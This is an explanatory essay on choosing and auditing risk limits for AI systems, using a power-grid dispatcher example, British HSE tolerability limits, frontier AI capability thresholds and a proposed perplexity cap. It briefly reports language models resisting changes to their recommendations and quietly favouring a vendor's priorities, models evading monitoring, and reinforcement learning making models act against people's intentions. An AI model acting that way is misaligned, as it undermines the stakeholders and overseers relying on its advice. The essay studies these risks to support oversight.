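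The evidence is less relevant where people know the underlying laws and have plenty of data. For example, a rule of thumb would be a poor substitute for the equations for power flows. Grid operators combine a simple rule with a detailed model. Under the "N−1" rule, the grid must keep working if any single major component fails. Checking this requires a good model of power flows but no estimate of how likely each failure is. The rule can still miss combinations of problems, and the Iberian blackout had many interacting causes.

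Fixed rules also have an advantage for AI agents that use software tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that guardrails based on language models only make violations less likely, whereas a symbolic rule can enforce a specific requirement every time. A dispatcher without permission to disconnect a hospital can't do so, however badly it predicts the consequences. But the paper says it is unclear whether existing symbolic rules cover the requirements that arise in practice.

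### A checklist for choosing

1. Compare the threshold with a rough range for the risk. If stakeholders' threshold is 0.001 and engineers put the risk between 0.01 and 0.05, refuse the system without building a model.
2. Estimate what a perfect model would be worth. If it would cost more to build than that, use the best rough estimate.
3. Look for a fixed rule or a physical safeguard that prevents the worst outcome or limits its size. It may make the remaining risk small enough to measure through trials.
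4. Divide 3 by the limit to find how many clean trials are necessary. Rely on trials only if a failure would be tolerable and the operator can finish them before the system or its surroundings change.
5. If trials would take too long, model the parts that have known laws or plentiful data. For human behaviour and other poorly understood parts, use a range of possibilities.
6. Test the model on past failures and near misses that its builders didn't use. Check how many dangerous cases it misses, since overall accuracy can be misleading.
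7. Compare the model with a simple rule on the same cases, and keep the simple rule unless the model clearly does better.
8. If the AI system can learn to exploit the model, add checks that don't depend on it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends this even for Scientist AI, whose predictions it would supplement with partly independent controls.
9. Write down the assumptions that could reverse the decision in words that stakeholders can understand. If nobody can do this, don't rely on the model alone to approve the system.

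## Publishing the rule and checking it in use

Stakeholders can't challenge a rule effectively unless they can redo the calculation behind it. They need the list of outcomes, the utilities and their source, the method of combining people's answers, the probability estimates, the limit, the response when a plan crosses it, and the date of the next revision. If any of these is missing, the operator can change the decision without anyone noticing.

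A grid operator might publish something like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the AI system may dispatch power in the region during 2027 |
| Outcomes and utilities | Works as intended: 1. Not deployed, including today's blackout risk: 0. One-town outage: −20. Regional blackout: −1,000 |
| Source of utilities | Standard gambles with 60 residents, businesses and hospital managers in May 2026, including 12 people who depend on medical equipment at home |
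| Combination | Median answer for each outcome, counting the saving from a working system as 1 for everyone |
| Yearly probabilities | One-town outage: 1%. Regional blackout: 0.02% (weight 0.8) or 0.12% (weight 0.2), from two versions of the operator's grid model |
| Limit | Allow the system if its expected utility is above 0 |
| Response in operation | Human dispatchers take over when the AI system's schedule has a higher expected loss than theirs, allowing for the loss from the handover |
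| Revision | 1 December 2027, or earlier after a regional blackout, a major software update or an outcome missing from the list |

The average chance of a regional blackout is 0.04%, so the system works as intended with a probability of 98.96%. Its expected utility is 0.9896 − 0.01 × 20 − 0.0004 × 1,000 = 0.39, so the operator allows it. An outsider can also see what the decision depends on. If the pessimistic model is right, the expected utility is −0.41. Counting the saving as 1 for everyone is also a judgement about whose interests matter, and a patient on home dialysis may want to dispute it.

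The rule should also state whose risk each figure describes. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calculates risks for hypothetical people, as its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* explains. For a nuclear plant, one such person might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. Real people can then compare their own circumstances with the hypothetical person's. The method also stops an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing workers before any of them has been exposed for long. A grid operator could likewise calculate the risk for a hypothetical person on home dialysis in a village with a single power line.

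### Open formulas and hidden inputs

An operator could publish every line of this table without disclosing how it estimated the 0.02% and 0.12%. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic but not the estimates, which are the source of most of the doubt.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

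Grid operators also have good reasons for secrecy, because a list of a network's weak points would help saboteurs. They could at least follow METR's example and publish which inputs they are withholding and whether the decision depends on them. An independent reviewer should see the withheld inputs. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

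Regulators can also publish the inputs. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority advises planners on building near sites that hold dangerous substances. Its *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026), a consultation draft, covers accident frequencies and modelling parameters for all sectors. Standard frequencies may fit a particular site badly, but everyone can see them, and a site's owner can't quietly choose lower ones.

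### Tolerability limits in Britain

HSE divides risks into three regions. It treats an individual's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 1,000 for workers or one in 10,000 for the public, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adopting any safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

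HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, shows how this worked at major chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A measure that would prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 in total, would therefore be worth £330,000. The operator might have to spend about that much if the risk was just above the broadly acceptable region, and up to ten times as much if it was near the upper limit. HSE admitted that it was unclear how the multiplier should rise in between.

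Accidents that kill many people at once need a separate limit. Regulators plot them on an F–N curve, in which *F* is the cumulative frequency of accidents with *N* or more deaths, as CER's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document*, from Ireland's energy regulator, defines it. HSE's published limit is a single point: an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The COMAH guidance extends this to a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so that accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be ten times as rare. It puts the lower boundary at one hundredth of the upper one:

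| Deaths in one accident | Intolerable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 5 million a year |

The slope represents a preference. A slope of −1 suits someone who thinks 500 deaths in one accident are ten times as bad as 50. Anyone who thinks they are more than ten times as bad would want a steeper line.

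The guidance also converts the two boundaries into expected deaths per million years, giving 75,000 for the upper line and 520 for the lower. The second figure is 144 times smaller than the first, although the lower line is only 100 times below the upper. HSE seems to have stopped the two sums at different points. Expected deaths per year are the sum of *F* over every value of *N*, because an accident with three deaths counts once each towards *F*(1), *F*(2) and *F*(3). On the upper line, *F* is 0.01/*N*, and adding this up to 1,000 deaths gives 0.075 deaths a year, or 75,000 per million years. The lower line gives 520 per million years if the sum stops at 100 deaths. Readers have to guess these cut-offs to reproduce the figures.

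A regulator that publishes a risk limit also needs to publish what it will do when the limit is exceeded. Around 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites each had more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident harming 50 or more people. Yet its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, which concerns the number of people harmed at once. Instead, it asked site owners to adopt cheap measures voluntarily.

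HSE describes the middle region as typical of risks that people tolerate in return for benefits, so the limits depend on how a regulator interprets public preferences. Public concern can also override the numbers. Britain banned people under 18 from certain work with lead mainly on ethical grounds, and a consultation confirmed that the concern persisted. HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates, which is a sensible precaution when the estimates are poor.

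### Limits for frontier AI

AI companies have mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on how much harm it may cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared the two approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, shortly after 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define intolerable risks. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold triggers extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon.

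Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, partly because they discourage companies from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base many decisions on, and that a strict limit might tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

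For example, suppose stakeholders accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that criminals use a model to cause a regional blackout. Analysts estimate the chance at one in 10,000 for models that fail a hacking test and one in 200 for models that pass it. Passing the test then becomes the capability threshold, and any model that passes needs safeguards that remove at least 80% of the risk. Stakeholders supplied only the one-in-1,000 limit, and everything else came from a world model. If the world model is wrong, the capability threshold no longer reflects what stakeholders wanted.

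The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. They have to justify which tiers they consider acceptable, leave a safety margin, and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. The company, not the Code, proposes the level of acceptable risk, and the EU's AI Office reviews it.

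Company frameworks follow the same pattern. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its thresholds concern capabilities, and it doesn't state how likely such an outcome is allowed to be. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels". Meta's framework of February 2025 came closer to an outcome limit, because it began with catastrophic scenarios and its test was whether a model would uniquely enable one. An outsider can use these documents to check whether a company applied its safeguards, but not whether the public would accept the remaining risk.

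| Limit | What it restricts | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's tolerability limits | Deaths and their frequency | National regulator |
| American aviation limit | Catastrophic failures per flight hour | National regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, optionally risk estimates | Each company, subject to review |
| Company frameworks | Mostly capabilities | Each company |

Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators are the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. The case for this is strong because a company gains from releasing a model while much of the harm would fall on others.

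### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss a limit even further removed from outcomes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

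*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. The best argument for a proxy is that stakeholders can't value outcomes nobody can describe, but developers can measure a model's loss before it has harmed anyone.

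The weakness is that perplexity can fail to track capability. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss depends only on pretraining, when a model learns from text, and not on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

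In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from 19 openly available models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap pushed companies to work harder on other methods. Kaplan expects that it would, and thinks more reinforcement learning could make models more likely to act against people's intentions.

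Companies could also manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. They want auditors to inspect training methods and data for subtler versions of this. Even honest companies can get different scores for equally good predictions, because their models divide text into different pieces. If two models have a total loss of 130 on the same passage, one that splits it into 130 pieces scores 1.0 and one that splits it into 200 scores 0.65. Davidmanheim warns that comparing scores per piece would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Ivanov's adjusted scores avoid this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide a shared set of test texts.

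Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider scheme. Kaplan would also track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would make the limit harder to get around, but they are all still proxies, and no hospital director can state how bad a loss of 0.7 would be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that society must decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rules. Most of the entries in the grid table are therefore still blank.

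### Auditing a rule

An auditor should first compare predictions with what happened. Blackouts are too rare for this, so the operator should publish predictions for more frequent events too. If its model predicts 12 serious voltage disturbances a year and 20 occur, someone should look for a fault in the model, because luck alone would produce a number that high only about 2% of the time.

The next test is to change the utilities and see when the decision reverses. In the published rule, a regional blackout is 1,000 times as bad as a working system is good, and the decision reverses when that ratio reaches about 1,970. A single hesitant respondent's answers can span ratios from about 500 to 2,000, so the decision could reverse within one person's range of answers.

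If a commercial language model helps make the decision, the auditor should test whether its advice can change at all. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave several models 20 choices between two options and varied the circumstances. Training one open model to follow its developer's values made it much less able to change its recommendation, even for legitimate reasons, and leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. In a second test, the same kind of training changed which stakeholders a model's recommendations favoured. An operator could carefully collect local people's utilities and still end up following a software vendor's priorities. To check for this, the auditor can give the model utilities that clearly require the opposite decision and see whether its recommendation changes.

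Finally, the operator should log every override, including those in which staff cancel a handover that the gatekeeper ordered. Each entry should include the scores of both schedules, the reason for the override and the result. If staff keep cancelling handovers during storms, either the forecasts overestimate the danger or the staff know about a harm that nobody listed. The log can't show what would have happened under the rejected schedule, so the operator should save that schedule and simulate it later to distinguish needless interventions from those that prevented a blackout.

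### Signs that the decision came first

A rule can pass all these checks and still be a justification for something the operator had already decided. An auditor should be suspicious if:

- The operator set the limit after seeing the risk estimate, and the estimate falls just inside it.
- Successive drafts all move in the same direction. In the grid rule, cutting the weight on the pessimistic model from 0.6 to 0.2 would turn a refusal into an approval.
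- The utilities have no date, or nobody can name the people who supplied them.
- The harm that critics mention most often isn't on the list of outcomes.
- The decision stays the same even with absurd inputs, such as a blackout a million times as bad as a working system is good.
- The same rule would ban the present arrangement, and the operator has never explained why it tolerates that.

The operator can guard against the first of these by depositing a dated copy of the risk estimate with an outside body before the interviews begin, and keeping it from the respondents and from whoever sets the limit until the interviews are finished and the limit is set. Fixing the utilities and the limit before anyone estimates the risk would also prevent it, but interviewers need a rough estimate to know which gambles to ask about.
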